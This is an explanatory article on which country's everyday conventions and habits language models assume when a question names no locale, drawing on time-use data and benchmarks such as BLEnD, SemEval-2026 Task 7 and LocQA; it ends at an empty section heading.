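# Whose everyday world language models assume when they estimate ordinary quantities

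## What does it mean for a language model to assume an everyday world?

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models, and people ask them for everyday quantities, such as what something costs, what distance counts as far, how long a job takes, or when a household eats. Many of these numbers depend on the locale, meaning a country or region with its own units, currency, prices, rules and habits. Users often don't mention their locale, and whatever number the model then gives will fit some places better than others.

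A sensible answer to "What time should I invite guests for dinner?" depends on when people eat, which varies by country. Martín-Olalla (2017), in *Latitudinal trends in human primary activities*, compared time-use surveys, in which people record their day in short time slots, from seventeen European countries, the United States and Canada. Among employees on weekdays, dinner peaked at 18:10 in Canada, 18:40 in the United States and the United Kingdom, 20:05 in France, 20:15 in Italy and 21:25 in Spain. In Norway, where the figures cover the general population, it peaked at 16:40. Some of these diaries date from the last century, and people may eat at a different time when they have guests, but the gap between Norway and Spain is nearly five hours. These countries are all Western. *Complex Daily Activities, Country-Level Diversity, and Smartphone Sensing* (2023), which followed phone users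 in five countries, adds Mongolia, where dinner peaked before 18:00, and Paraguay, where it peaked at 18:00 or later.

A reply of "seven o'clock" therefore falls more than two hours after the Norwegian peak and more than two hours before the Spanish one. Any other single time would also be far from the peak in some country. *Location Not Found* (Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues, 2026), which presents the LocQA benchmark, calls a question like this locale-ambiguous, because its correct answer depends on a locale that the question does not name. The model's default is the answer it gives anyway, or the locale which that answer fits. Saying that a model "assumes" a country means only that its answers fit that country better than they fit others. It does not imply that anything inside the model corresponds to a decision about countries.

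### Four kinds of answer

Conventions are the simplest case. A country's currency, the unit on its road signs and its emergency number each have a correct answer that anyone who knows the country can look up. Some countries mix units (Britain marks its roads in miles and sells petrol in litres), but those rules are documented too.

Prices are matters of fact too, but each fact concerns one shop on one day. The question "What does a litre of milk cost in Brazil?" therefore has a range of true answers, which a statistician can average. A model can still be clearly wrong about a price, and a price that was right last year can be wrong now.

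Questions about habits have no correct answer, even after the user names the country. An answer can only give the share of people who do something at a given hour or in a given way. Martín-Olalla's peaks mark the times when the most people are eating, but those people may be a small part of the population. The diaries also do not separate snacks from meals. Bhatia and Shwartz (2023), in *GD-COMET*, mention the length of a wedding and breakfast foods as further examples of what researchers call geo-diverse commonsense, everyday knowledge that people share within a place but that differs between places.

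Differences in mealtimes between countries can also reflect both habit and convention. Spain's clocks run 72 minutes ahead of the sun, and Italy's run 11 minutes ahead. Measured by the sun, Spanish employees dine only ten minutes later than Italian ones. The remaining hour of the difference in clock time comes from the time zone. A model still has to give the clock time, because that is what the guests will read.

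The last kind of answer depends on how people interpret vague words, such as "evening" in "come over in the evening" or "a few" in "bring a few chairs". Shwartz (2022), in *Good Night at 4 pm?!*, asked 349 online workers in the United States, India, Brazil and Italy when morning, noon, afternoon, evening and night begin and end. Morning was much the same everywhere, while afternoon and evening varied more. Night began on average at 18:59 for the Americans, 18:22 for the Italians, 16:49 for the Indians and 15:16 for the Brazilians, many of whom pointed out that Portuguese uses one word, *noite*, for both evening and night. Words of quantity are vague in a similar way. In the standard formal treatment, which *Cross-Linguistic Variation in the Meaning of Quantifiers* sets out, "many balloons are red" is true when the share of red balloons exceeds a number that depends on the context. As with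 habits, usage varies within a country and no single answer is correct, so someone who starts the evening at five has not made a mistake in the way that someone who pays in euros in Brazil has.

For all four kinds, it helps to distinguish the unit from the magnitude. The unit is what an answer is expressed in, such as dollars or kilometres, and the magnitude is how large the thing is. An oven at 40 °C and an oven at 104 °F, for example, are equally hot. If a user in Portugal asks what a small flat costs to rent and the model converts a typical American rent to euros, the answer has the right unit but still reflects American rents. This error is easy to miss because the euro sign makes the answer look local.

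### From probable text to an estimate

A language model has no table of dinner times to consult. Given a question, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word, a part of a word or a few digits. Once a token is in place it does the same for the next. If the tokens happen to be "18", ":" and "30", the probability of the complete answer "18:30" is a product:

P("18") × P(":" after "18") × P("30" after "18:") × P(stop after "18:30")

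In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, Ansari (2026) used this method to compute how likely models are to choose each whole number when someone asks for a random one. Without the last factor, the probability of "1" would include that of every answer beginning with 1, such as "17", so the probabilities of different answers would overlap. If an answer can be written in several ways, such as "6:30 pm" and "half past six", their probabilities have to be added together.

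A given prompt always produces the same probability distribution over answers. A separate step, called decoding, uses that distribution to produce a single reply, which is all the user sees. Greedy decoding picks the most likely token each time, while sampling draws tokens at random according to their probabilities. Raising a setting called temperature makes unlikely tokens more likely to be drawn.

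When the question leaves the locale open, the distribution has a useful decomposition:

**P(answer | question) = Σ over locales of P(answer | question, locale) × P(locale | question)**

The bar means "given". P(answer | question, locale) is the probability of an answer once the locale is settled; for Spain, it should be high around 21:25. P(locale | question) is the weight of a locale given the user's wording, including the language, the spelling and any place or shop mentioned. The formula multiplies the two for each locale and adds up the products.

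This is the ordinary rule for averaging over something unknown. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021) applies it to language models in general. The prompt leaves some hidden "concept" open, and the prediction is an average over concepts, weighted by how probable the prompt makes each one. There is good reason to expect a locale to behave like such a concept, because people who write about dinner mostly do not say where they are writing from. To predict their writing well, a program has to assign each place a probability roughly in proportion to its share of the texts.

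Still, the formula is a way to account for a model's answers and should not be read as a description of how the model produces them. *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (Miao, Zhu and Shwartz, 2026) uses nearly the same formula for its CAPRI dataset, to state what a model should do. It found that models given no clues about the country named the United States more than any other country but gave most measurements in metric units. A model that based every answer on one consistent guess about the country would not show this mismatch.

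Suppose there are only two countries, one where everybody dines at 18:30 and one where everybody dines at 21:00, and a model has learned both facts correctly. A question about dinner time names neither country. The model gives the early country a weight of 0.7 and the late one 0.3, so its distribution puts a probability of 0.7 on 18:30 and 0.3 on 21:00. The most likely answer is 18:30. The mean is 0.7 × 18.5 + 0.3 × 21 = 19.25 hours, or 19:15, a time when nobody in either country dines.

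Suppose that 70 per cent of users really do come from the country where people dine at 18:30, and 30 per cent from the country where they dine at 21:00. Always replying 18:30 is right for 70 per cent of users and misses by 45 minutes on average. Always replying 19:15, the weighted average, is right for nobody and misses by 63 minutes on average. Sampling produces "21:00" three times in ten, but the draws don't depend on who is asking, so a user gets the right time with probability 0.7² + 0.3², or 58 per cent. Always replying 18:30 scores best on these measures, but an accuracy score of 70 per cent doesn't show that all the wrong answers go to late diners.

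### Three failures behind one wrong answer

If a user from the late-dining country asks the question and gets "18:30", the reply is wrong for that user. Any of three quite different things might have produced it.

The model may not know the local answer. Its P(answer | question, locale) is then wrong for that country, and naming the country in the question will not help. Better training data can reduce this failure. COMET, an earlier system for everyday inferences, learned from statements written by North American crowd workers. Bhatia and Shwartz first trained its underlying model on 770,000 statements about particular cultures, and a system using the resulting inferences improved from 59.6 to 63.5 per cent accuracy on questions about film scenes from four world regions. The gain is modest and concerns general cultural knowledge more than numbers.

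A model may also know the local answer but weight the locales badly. Mor-Lan and colleagues make the same distinction between a model's capability and its propensity. *LUCid* (2026), a study of personalisation, found that models with no information about the user mostly answered location-sensitive questions from a US or Western standpoint and did not mention that the answer depended on the place. Whether a weighting is bad depends on what it should match, which is partly a value judgement. It could match the speakers of the question's language, the users of the product, or the population of the world. Matching how often each country appears in the training text is probably the worst option, because the people who write most about dinner online need not be the people who are asking.

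The third possibility is that the model ignores cues. A cue is anything in the conversation or its settings that suggests where the user lives. In the example of the invented countries, the user might mention a supermarket that people in the late country bring up nine times as often as people in the early one. The odds of early to late, which were 0.7 to 0.3, should then become 0.7 to 2.7. This gives the late country a weight of about 0.79 and makes 21:00 the most likely answer. If the model still answers 18:30, either it did not update its weights on the countries or it updated them without changing its answer.

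Asking the question in three versions can largely distinguish these failures. One version names the country, one only hints at it, and one does neither. A model that answers 21:00 when the country is named and 18:30 in the other two cases has the knowledge but is not using the hint. Its answer to the version without a hint shows its default, and whether that default is a fault depends on the yardstick. A benchmark that always names the country can detect only missing knowledge.

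### Base models and instruction-tuned models

The formula applies most naturally to a base model, a model trained only to predict text. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) compares such a model to an author who can write many characters. Further training turns the base model into an instruction-tuned model, an assistant that follows instructions, and nearly every chatbot runs on one. According to the paper, this training refines one character, the Assistant. A base model therefore continues a text about dinner as any of many writers might, each of whom lives somewhere, while a tuned model answers as one character who doesn't live anywhere.

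Tuning also narrows the range of answers. Ansari compared 15 pairs of base and tuned models, and in every pair the tuned model chose random numbers less evenly. He measured this by total variation distance, the share of probability that would have to move to make the spread even, which runs from 0 for a perfectly even spread to nearly 1. When one small Google model chose a number from 1 to 30, tuning raised the distance from 0.135 to 0.966, and the tuned version put practically all its probability on 17. The effect extends beyond numbers. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) drew ten answers to each of 200 questions from both versions of a Qwen model. The base version gave an average of 9.26 distinct answers per question, and the tuned version gave 3.58.

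*Spectrum Tuning* (2025) uses requests for the name of an Asian country to illustrate how a model is likely to choose a locale. A tuned model will often name the same country every time. A base model varies its answer, but the variation depends heavily on how often each country appears in the training text, so its choice is not neutral either.

The closest experimental match to the dinner example is in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026). They told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to answer A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, one answer per call. It answered A in all 200 calls. When they reversed the probabilities, it switched to B, so the instruction did affect its answers. When they asked it to describe the distribution in a single reply, it gave 0.70 and 0.30. Changing the temperature could not fix the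 problem, because the most lopsided cases would have needed a setting near 17 and the maximum is 2.

Tuning does not always have this effect. Among the smaller open models in the same study, the tuned version of Llama came within 0.02 of the 70/30 target, while its base version missed by 0.15. Averaged over five such tasks, however, the tuned version did worse than the base version in all three model families that Jang and colleagues compared. In a fourth family, OLMo-2, the error grew with each stage of tuning, from 0.236 to 0.442.

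These experiments used explicit probabilities and random numbers, so applying their results to countries is an inference. If it holds, measuring a default by repeating the same question can miss countries to which the model gives substantial weight. A tuned model could answer "18:30" a hundred times and still give the late-dining country a weight of 0.3. That weight might show up if the prompt asked for a list of likely dinner times and how common each one is.

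## How well do models know daily life in a country that is named?

If a user asks when people in Spain eat dinner, a wrong answer suggests that the model does not know Spanish habits, because the question names the country. Since 2021, researchers have measured this kind of knowledge with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with answers collected in advance. Nearly all of them name the country in every question.

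### The first benchmarks

GD-VCR (2021) tested models on questions about pictures of scenes in films and television series from several parts of the world. The questions require some local knowledge, for example to recognise a wedding. Models did much worse on scenes from outside the West, which Yin, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *GEOMLAMA*, attributed to a lack of geo-diverse knowledge. Bhatia and Shwartz's GD-COMET (2023) brought a modest gain on the GD-VCR questions.

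GeoMLAMA uses text rather than pictures. Annotators from the United States, China, India, Iran and Kenya chose 16 concepts that exist everywhere but differ from place to place, including measurement units, date formats, traffic rules, shower time, food and weddings. For each concept they wrote sentences with a gap, such as one about the usual colour of the dress at a Chinese wedding, and supplied the right answer for each country. The benchmark's 3,125 prompts come from only 25 sentences, each varied across five countries, five languages and five wordings.

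The models had to fill the gap from a short list of the right answers for all five countries and a few decoys. Guessing would score about 25 per cent. Most of the eleven models scored between 30 and 40 per cent, and within each family the largest model beat the smallest by less than 2.5 points.

Yin and colleagues found no American advantage in these models. All eleven did best on questions about the United States when the prompts were in Persian, and most did best on questions about China or India when the prompts were in English or Chinese. The researchers suggest the cause is reporting bias, people's tendency not to write down what everyone around them already knows. In English Wikipedia, "rice" appears with "staple food" 1,040 times, while "bread" does so only 33 times. Their evidence that the bias works country by country is weaker, because some counts are as low as three.

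The scoring may also have hidden an American advantage. A model tends to favour words that are common in its training text, so the researchers corrected for this:

**score = log P(answer | prompt with the country) − log P(answer | prompt without it)**

The corrected score measures how much naming the country raises an answer's probability, so it can penalise the country whose answers the model already gives by default. Suppose a model gives "white" a probability of 0.6 when the prompt names no country and 0.8 when it mentions an American wedding, while "red" goes from 0.1 to 0.15. The probability of "white" has risen by a third and that of "red" by half, so "red" gets the higher corrected score, although "white" is still more than five times as probable.

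The researchers also gave 625 of the items to GPT-3, a much larger OpenAI model, as open questions, which need no such correction. In English, GPT-3 got 69.0 per cent of the American answers right, 65.5 per cent of the Kenyan ones and between 54 and 58 per cent of the others. The difference between the American and Kenyan scores is a single answer. GeoMLAMA therefore provides little evidence that models know American life best, but it is too small to rule that out.

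### How BLEnD works

Myung, Lee and colleagues (2024) built *BLEnD*, a far larger test about things people seldom put online, such as what families do at weekends or what schoolchildren eat.

In each of 16 countries or regions, at least two local people wrote 10 to 15 questions on each of six subjects: food, sport, family, education, holidays and leisure, and working life. They had to avoid stereotyped topics and, as far as possible, plain facts. The researchers removed duplicates and questions that made sense in only one country, which left 500 templates. They put each country's name into each template, and native speakers translated the results into the local languages.

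Five annotators from the relevant country answered each question, giving up to three short answers each. When asked about street food, four of the five Americans named hot dogs, all five Mexicans named tacos, and four of the five Ethiopians named chips. Nearly all the annotators had spent at least half their lives in the country they answered for. North Korea was the exception because few people were available.

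On average, 3.16 out of five people, or 63.2 per cent, gave the most popular answer to a question. This is about what one would expect, since most of the questions concern habits, but it means that the answer key records a spread of opinion from a very small group. The same five people answered every question in half of the places, including Ethiopia, where all five were men under 40.

BLEnD puts the questions to models in two formats. In the short-answer format, the model answers in its own words, and a reply counts as correct if it contains any annotator's answer. "Tacos", which one American named as a street food, earns as much credit as "hot dogs". The score is the percentage of correct replies, averaged over two prompts, one of which has the model answer as a local explaining the country to a foreigner. In the multiple-choice format, which exists only in English, the model picks one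 of four options. The right option is the annotators' most popular answer, and the wrong ones are mostly popular answers from other countries.

### Large gaps between countries, and between languages

Averaged over the models in the study, the short-answer score was 79.22 per cent for the United States in English, 69.08 for Spain in Spanish, 50.78 for Iran in Persian and 12.18 for Ethiopia in Amharic. The gap between the United States and Ethiopia reflects command of the language as well as knowledge of the country. GPT-3.5 scored 3.7 per cent on Ethiopia in Amharic and 40.0 per cent on the same questions in English, so its Amharic score is a poor measure of what it had learned about Ethiopia.

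GPT-4, the best model overall, shows the pattern more fully. The figures are percentages from Myung and colleagues.

| Country or region (local language) | Short answers, local language | Short answers, English | Multiple choice, English |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States (English) | 83.2 | 83.2 | 93.3 |
| South Korea (Korean) | 81.0 | 69.7 | 88.1 |
| Spain (Spanish) | 79.0 | 67.9 | 92.0 |
| China (Chinese) | 77.3 | 70.9 | 93.7 |
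| Iran (Persian) | 73.0 | 65.5 | 86.5 |
| North Korea (Korean) | 49.3 | 46.6 | 78.6 |
| Northern Nigeria (Hausa) | 45.9 | 37.7 | 76.4 |
| Ethiopia (Amharic) | 25.9 | 46.0 | 66.5 |

Models usually answer better in the local language when it has plenty of text online. Some of that benefit may come from the scoring, because an English reply has to match a translation of what the annotators wrote. For languages with little text online, English usually works better, although GPT-4 did better in Hausa than in English. Comparing only English questions comes closer to measuring knowledge, and it reduces GPT-4's gap between the United States and Ethiopia from 57 points to 37, which is still large.

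GPT-4's scores on questions in Korean differ by 32 points between North and South Korea, a gap that poor Korean cannot explain. But its scores in Spanish differ by less than two points between Spain and Mexico. The training data seem to matter too. One version of Qwen, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored slightly higher than GPT-4 on China. HyperCLOVA X, from the South Korean company Naver, scored higher than GPT-4 on North Korea but only 30 per cent on Algeria.

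The length of the answer key could also favour some countries, but it cannot account for much of the gap. Any listed answer counts, and the American key has 4.38 different answers per question while the Ethiopian key has 2.55, so a model has more ways to be right about the United States. Yet models score high on South Korea despite its short key (2.83), and low on Assam, in India, which has the longest key (4.65).

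Myung and colleagues then had annotators examine 120 GPT-4 answers for each country or region that the automatic scoring had rejected. The annotators judged 48.33 per cent of the Ethiopian answers to be stereotypical, against 21.67 per cent for West Java and 0.83 per cent for the United States. These are shares of the rejected answers, not of all GPT-4's answers. GPT-4 answered most questions about Ethiopian food with injera, a sour flatbread, whether or not it fitted. It similarly overused the festival of Bihu in answers about Assam, and invented a "Bihu Tournament" as the region's most popular sporting event.

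GPT-4 sometimes answers from another country's point of view even when a country is named, and this kind of error matters more for the question of defaults. It did so in 12.5 per cent of the rejected answers about North Korea, where the other country was usually South Korea, and in 13.3 per cent of those about Azerbaijan. It also said that Greeks eat pumpkin pie at Halloween, which few Greeks celebrate, and that golf is among the favourite sports of elderly Greeks.

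### The 2026 competition

The largest follow-up to BLEnD is a competition, *SemEval-2026 Task 7* (Ousidhoum, Myung and colleagues, 2026), which extended it to 33 language-culture pairs, adding places such as Morocco, Japan, Sweden, Ecuador and the Basque Country. Competing teams were not allowed to train their systems on the questions. The organisers also ran GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, with simple instructions and no other help.

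On the new questions, GPT-4.1 averaged 59.5 per cent for short answers and 92.7 per cent for multiple choice. Its short-answer scores ranged from 31.2 per cent for Morocco in Arabic to 85.2 per cent for Singapore in English. For Ireland it scored 60 per cent in English and 41 per cent in Irish, though the daily life in question is the same and nearly everyone there speaks English.

The teams barely improved on this. The winner on short answers, a team called king001, used retrieval, in which the system first searches a collection of documents and then gives the model the relevant passages along with the question. It used the newer GPT-5.2 and also averaged 59.5 per cent. The best multiple-choice system, from the team GUIR, reached 94.8 per cent. It had GPT-5-mini reason through each question, compared its answers across countries, and had three copies of a model debate the cases that remained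 doubtful.

The results look very different on the older BLEnD questions, which have been public since 2024. On these, king001 scored 99.6 per cent for the United States, 97.8 per cent for Ethiopia and 100 per cent for China. The annotators disagreed with one another so often that even an Ethiopian would struggle to match 97.8 per cent. Ousidhoum and colleagues suspect contamination, meaning that GPT-5 and Google's Gemini models were trained on the published questions and answers and the systems were recalling them. They inferred this from the scores, and because of this suspicion the organisers ranked the teams on the new questions only. It is also risky to treat a high score on the original BLEnD as a sign of better local knowledge in any model trained since 2024.

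GPT-4.1 itself shows no sign of this. On the old questions it scored 80.2 per cent for the United States and 35.4 per cent for Ethiopia in Amharic, compared with 83.2 and 25.9 for GPT-4 two years earlier. The scoring may have changed slightly between the two studies, so the American scores are best treated as unchanged. The Ethiopian gain of nearly ten points is probably real, but the gap between the two countries is still 45 points.

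Retrieval had mixed effects. The team CultRAG tested its system with and without retrieval and found that retrieval helped on less well-documented cultures, including Ethiopia and Japan, but sometimes lowered scores for the United Kingdom and the United States. This may be because a model can already give the common answer for a well-documented country, so an extra passage can only confirm that answer or distract from it. King001, which used retrieval, scored 17 points higher than GPT-4.1 for Ecuador in Spanish and 8 higher for Ireland in Irish, but 14 lower for Singapore in Tamil and 6 lower for France in French. The two used different models, so these differences cannot be attributed to retrieval alone.

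GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.2 are well behind the strongest models of late 2026, so newer models may know more than these scores suggest. But GPT-4.1 alone tied with GPT-5.2 with retrieval, which hints that something besides the models' knowledge is keeping the short-answer score near 60 per cent. The marking method is probably part of the cause.

### Why multiple choice gives much higher scores

Guessing accounts for very little of the 33-point difference between GPT-4.1's two averages. If a model knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses among four options for the rest, its score is *k* + (1 − *k*)/4. Under this formula, a model that scores 92.7 per cent knows about 90 per cent of the answers.

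The choice of questions explains some of the rest. For the multiple-choice version, Myung and colleagues dropped every question that annotators in any country had marked as not applicable, and every question on which no two annotators from the country concerned agreed. The remaining questions cover the part of daily life on which people have a usual answer.

The wrong options also make the task easier, because they come from other countries. A question about Ethiopian street food might offer chips alongside Mexican tacos, Azerbaijani doner kebabs and American hot dogs. It would not offer injera, the stereotyped answer GPT-4 gives when it answers freely, because no other country's annotators would have named it. Multiple choice therefore tests whether a model can tell one country's habits from another's, which is easier than knowing what people in a country usually do.

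Automatic marking of short answers rejects many good ones. Annotators who reviewed GPT-4's 120 rejected answers about the United Kingdom gave them 82.5 per cent of the possible credit, counting half a point for an answer that holds only in some circumstances. The figure was 66.7 per cent for the United States and 27.9 per cent for Ethiopia. If those samples are typical, GPT-4's true score would be about 97 per cent for the United Kingdom, rather than the automatic 83, and about 47 per cent for Ethiopia, rather than 26. The gap between the two countries would narrow only from 57 points to 50. GUIR found a similar problem in Persian, where human judges scored its system 18 points higher than the automatic marking did, because Persian words take many forms that the software fails to match.

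The two formats still rank countries in almost the same order. Across countries, the correlation between average English short-answer scores and multiple-choice scores is 0.98. Either format can therefore show which countries models answer less accurately about, but not give a trustworthy figure for how often a model is right about daily life in a particular place.

### How the tests mark a time of day

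Everyday quantities are only part of these benchmarks, and the marking suits them worst. BLEnD's instructions to annotators use the question of when people leave work as their example. "18:00" or "19:00" is acceptable, but a sentence explaining that some people leave at half past five and others at six is not. Ousidhoum and colleagues ask for the usual time of dinner in hours and minutes, such as "20:00". Specifying the format prevents one kind of false error, in which a model is marked wrong for writing "8 pm" because the key has "20:00".

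The marking then treats these times as words, so an answer gets credit only if it matches one that an annotator gave. Suppose five Spanish annotators write 21:00, 21:00, 21:00, 21:30 and 22:00. A model that answers 20:30 gets no credit, the same as one that answers 08:00, while 22:00 earns full marks although only one annotator gave it. A model that answered 21:25, the actual peak of Spanish weekday dinners in Martín-Olalla's time-use data, would also fail, because people asked for a mealtime tend to give a round number.

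The organisers used strict matching because they did not want to accept answers that are merely similar in meaning, such as cake for croissant as a breakfast food. But the difference between two times can be measured exactly, unlike the difference between two foods. If the expected answer is 19:00, scoring the error in minutes would separate a near miss such as 19:30 from a much larger error. The present marking ignores the size of the error, so a low score on such an item could come from a model that is always half an hour out or from one that answers at random.

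A related weakness of the multiple-choice version is that a wrong option can be almost the same as the right one. Before using another country's answer as a wrong option, the researchers had GPT-4 check whether it meant the same as a right answer, or whether one was a kind of the other, like "apple" and "fruit". By that rule 19:30 and 19:00 are different answers, so 19:30 could appear as a wrong option beside 19:00 unless a local annotator had also written 19:30. For the 2026 questions, local reviewers checked that only one option was right, which should have removed the worst cases.

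### What these tests leave out by naming the country

BLEnD names the country in every question, so a model could answer all of them correctly and still give an American dinner time to everyone who asks without naming a country.

GeoMLAMA is a partial exception. Yin and colleagues also ran their prompts with the country removed and counted how often the models' choices matched each country's answers. With English prompts, the choices of mT5-large, a Google model, matched India's answers 60.6 per cent of the time, Kenya's 57.5 per cent and America's 40.7 per cent, the lowest of the five countries. With Persian prompts, it matched America's answers best. The model's default thus depended on the language of the prompt, but the language did not favour the country one would expect.

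Oddly, mT5-large scored lower for all five countries when the English prompts named the country than when they did not. For India, its score fell from 60.6 to 49.1 per cent. The most likely cause is the scoring correction, which subtracts what the model would have answered without a country. For India, that answer was often right. When the prompt names no country, there is nothing to subtract, so those results probably reflect the model's uncorrected preferences.

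These preferences come from small models from 2022 or earlier, which filled gaps in 25 sentences about topics such as weddings and traffic rules. Current assistants have had much more training, including instruction tuning, which narrows a model's answers, and their defaults may be quite different. Mor-Lan and colleagues built LocQA from questions that don't name a country to measure those defaults.

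## Which country do models assume when none is named?

LocQA has 44 questions that don't name a country, such as "What is the legal drinking age?" and "How many working hours are there in a week?" Mor-Lan and colleagues had annotators translate them into 12 languages and look up the answers for countries with at least a million native speakers of each language. This gave 2,156 answers across 49 locales. Spanish has 20 locales, while Hebrew, Hindi, Italian and Japanese have one each. The United States appears under both English and Spanish.

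The translators had to keep the questions vague about place. In Hebrew they used a general word for "parliament", because "Knesset" would have pointed to Israel. The language is therefore the only clue to the user's country. A language like French is a weak clue, because people speak it in France, Haiti and Mali.

Most of LocQA's questions are about public facts, such as a country's currency, its electric plugs or the date of its constitution. A few are about everyday quantities, including working hours, paid holiday and the retirement age. None are about prices, distances or mealtimes, so LocQA offers only indirect evidence on those.

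The researchers put the questions to 32 models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4, without further instructions. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then checked which of the local answers each reply contained and whether it contained the American one. Human reviewers checked a sample of 80 of these judgements and agreed with 92 per cent of them.

### How often the American answer appears

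Counting American answers alone would exaggerate the bias, because many of them are right elsewhere too. A model that answers "Saturday and Sunday" to an Italian question about the weekend may simply have assumed Italy. LocQA therefore subtracts the overlap:

**US bias = observed share of American answers − expected share of American answers**

The observed share is the proportion of questions for which the model's reply includes the American answer. The expected share is the proportion of question-locale pairs for which the American answer is right. The researchers calculate the difference between the two for each of the 11 languages other than English and average the results.

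In a made-up example, a language is spoken in two countries, so four questions make eight question-locale pairs. The American answer is right for two of those pairs, so the expected share is 0.25. If a model gives the American answer to three of the four questions, the observed share is 0.75 and the US bias is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.50. A model that picked one of the two countries at random for each question would have a US bias of about zero.

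The average score across the 32 models was 0.24. Replies included the American answer 50 per cent of the time, while that answer was right for 26 per cent of the pairs. Scores ranged from about zero for Falcon 3 to 0.42 for Grok 4. The ranking partly reflects how often each model gave a recognisable answer, which had a correlation of 0.80 with its score. The judge found no matching answer in 18.2 per cent of replies, but excluding those replies left the ranking mostly unchanged.

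Mor-Lan and colleagues sorted the replies that leaned towards the United States into four types.

| Type | Example from LocQA | Share of replies |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion: the right local answer plus the American one | A Korean reply gives the phone codes of Korea, the United States and Canada, and Japan | 17.5% |
| Selection: one of several valid answers, matching the American one | A Spanish reply gives 911 as the emergency number, which is right for Mexico but not for Spain | 8.7% |
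| Erasure: the American answer instead of a local one | A French reply dates "the constitution" to 17 September 1787 | 6.5% |
| Framing: a comparison with the United States | A Spanish reply about verb forms adds the English ones for comparison | 1.4% |

Erasure is a mistake, since few people who ask about the constitution in French mean the American one. Selection is harder to interpret. Mexico has more Spanish speakers than any other country, so a model that answers "911" to a question in Spanish may have assumed Mexico.

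The bias also varied by subject. It was 0.30 for questions about the state and the country, but only 0.07 for leisure and culture, which includes the retirement age and the average number of children in a family. It was lowest for law, at 0.05, but the American answer was already right for 54 per cent of the pairs there, which left less room for an excess of American answers. The low figure for leisure and culture may mean that models favour American answers less on questions about ordinary life than on questions about institutions, but it rests on very few questions.

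### Is a list of countries a sign of US bias?

The Korean reply in the table answered the question "What is my international telephone country code?" The model replied that it depended on the user's location and gave several examples. That is arguably a good reply, but LocQA counts it as biased because it includes the American code. The Japanese code in the same list doesn't affect the score. A model that always listed ten countries, with the United States last, would therefore still get a high US bias score.

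Even a reply that contains only correct answers for the language's own countries can raise the score. In the invented example, the two pairs for which the American answer is right might belong to different questions. A model that gave only the two countries' correct answers to every question would then include the American answer in two of its four replies, and its US bias would be 0.25. The effect is stronger in Spanish because the United States is one of the 20 locales, so a complete list would always contain the American answer. The effect disappears for languages with a single locale.

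As a rough estimate, leaving out all the intrusions would lower the observed share from 50 to 32.5 per cent and the average US bias from 0.24 to about 0.07. That estimate is probably too low, because a habit of adding the United States to a list, rather than Brazil or India, is itself a kind of US bias. Measuring the habit would require counting how often Brazilian or Indian answers appear in the same lists. LocQA contains those answers, but its US bias score does not use them.

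Mor-Lan and colleagues also tried naming the country, which removes any need for a list, with prompts such as "Locale: Mexico. What is the currency?" They then measured how often each model's errors were the American answer. Among models that got more than 70 per cent of the answers right, this share was larger in the more accurate ones (a correlation of 0.64). As models improve, their random mistakes seem to disappear faster than their American ones. However, this describes only the mix of errors, and a very accurate model makes few errors of any kind.

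### Large and small countries that share a language

If a model assumes France, a French speaker in Haiti can get the wrong answer even without any American influence. LocQA measures this regional bias by dividing a country's share of the matches in a model's replies by the share expected from the answer key. A country that should account for 10 per cent of the matches but accounts for 12 per cent scores 1.2.

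In Spanish, models favoured Spain, Mexico, Argentina and the United States over Honduras, Bolivia, Nicaragua and El Salvador. In French, they favoured France over Haiti, Mali and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. In English, they favoured the United States over South Africa, New Zealand and Australia.

A country's score rises with the logarithm of the number of people there who speak the language. Ten times as many speakers add about 0.19 to the score, so a country with 100 million speakers would score about 0.38 higher than one with a million. This curve accounts for 41 per cent of the variation between countries, compared with 14 per cent for a straight line. Small countries therefore score higher than they would if scores were proportional to population.

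Population explains less than half of the variation. The Democratic Republic of the Congo scores low despite being one of the largest French-speaking countries, which suggests that wealth, or how much people in a country publish online, also matters.

Regional bias was by far the strongest in leisure and culture, where models mostly did not give American answers. Someone in Honduras who asks in Spanish about the retirement age may therefore be more likely to get an answer for Mexico or Spain than one for the United States.

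### When a model has to choose one country

An audit of legal and administrative questions avoids LocQA's difficulty with lists by putting lists in a separate category. In *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, Wang and Suresh (2026) tested four models from American companies and three from Chinese companies. They gave each model 60 short prompts, such as "unemployment insurance and its coverage", each in English and Chinese. Each prompt was given with no added instruction, with a request to be helpful and concise, and with a request for only one answer. A bilingual annotator read all 2,520 replies and recorded whose rules each one mainly described. A second person checked 150 of the replies and agreed with the annotator on 83 per cent.

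The table pools the seven models and gives percentages of replies, calculated from Wang and Suresh's figures for the American and Chinese groups.

| Prompt language | Added instruction | American rules | Chinese rules | Another place's rules | Several countries | General principles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | None | 24 | 4 | 1 | 46 | 25 |
| English | Give one answer | 75 | 1 | 16 | 0 | 8 |
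| Chinese | None | 1 | 51 | 0 | 12 | 35 |
| Chinese | Give one answer | 2 | 53 | 1 | 0 | 43 |

When models could answer freely in English, they usually compared countries or kept to general principles. When they had to choose one country's law, they described American law about 75 per cent of the time, so the comparisons hid a strong American default, even though fewer than a quarter of the world's English speakers live in the United States. A tuned model that has to give one answer tends to pick the likeliest, so the 75 per cent mainly shows that the United States is the likeliest country for about three-quarters of the topics, not that a model gives it a weight of 0.75.

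The Chinese replies show no such hidden default. The one-answer instruction also eliminated the lists in Chinese, but the share of American rules rose only from 1 to 2 per cent. If Chinese is typical of the languages in LocQA, many of the intrusions in LocQA are additions to a local answer and do not show that the model would otherwise have assumed the United States. It may not be typical, because Chinese has far more online text than Hindi or Hebrew and a very large home country.

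The developer's nationality mattered much less than the language. Under all three instructions, GPT-5.4 never based a Chinese reply on American rules, and the Chinese model Qwen3-8B never based an English reply on Chinese rules. Choosing a country by language suits most users, but it fails a Chinese speaker in Canada who needs Canadian rules. This is one reason Wang and Suresh want models to ask for the user's location.

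### American assumptions in replies to real questions

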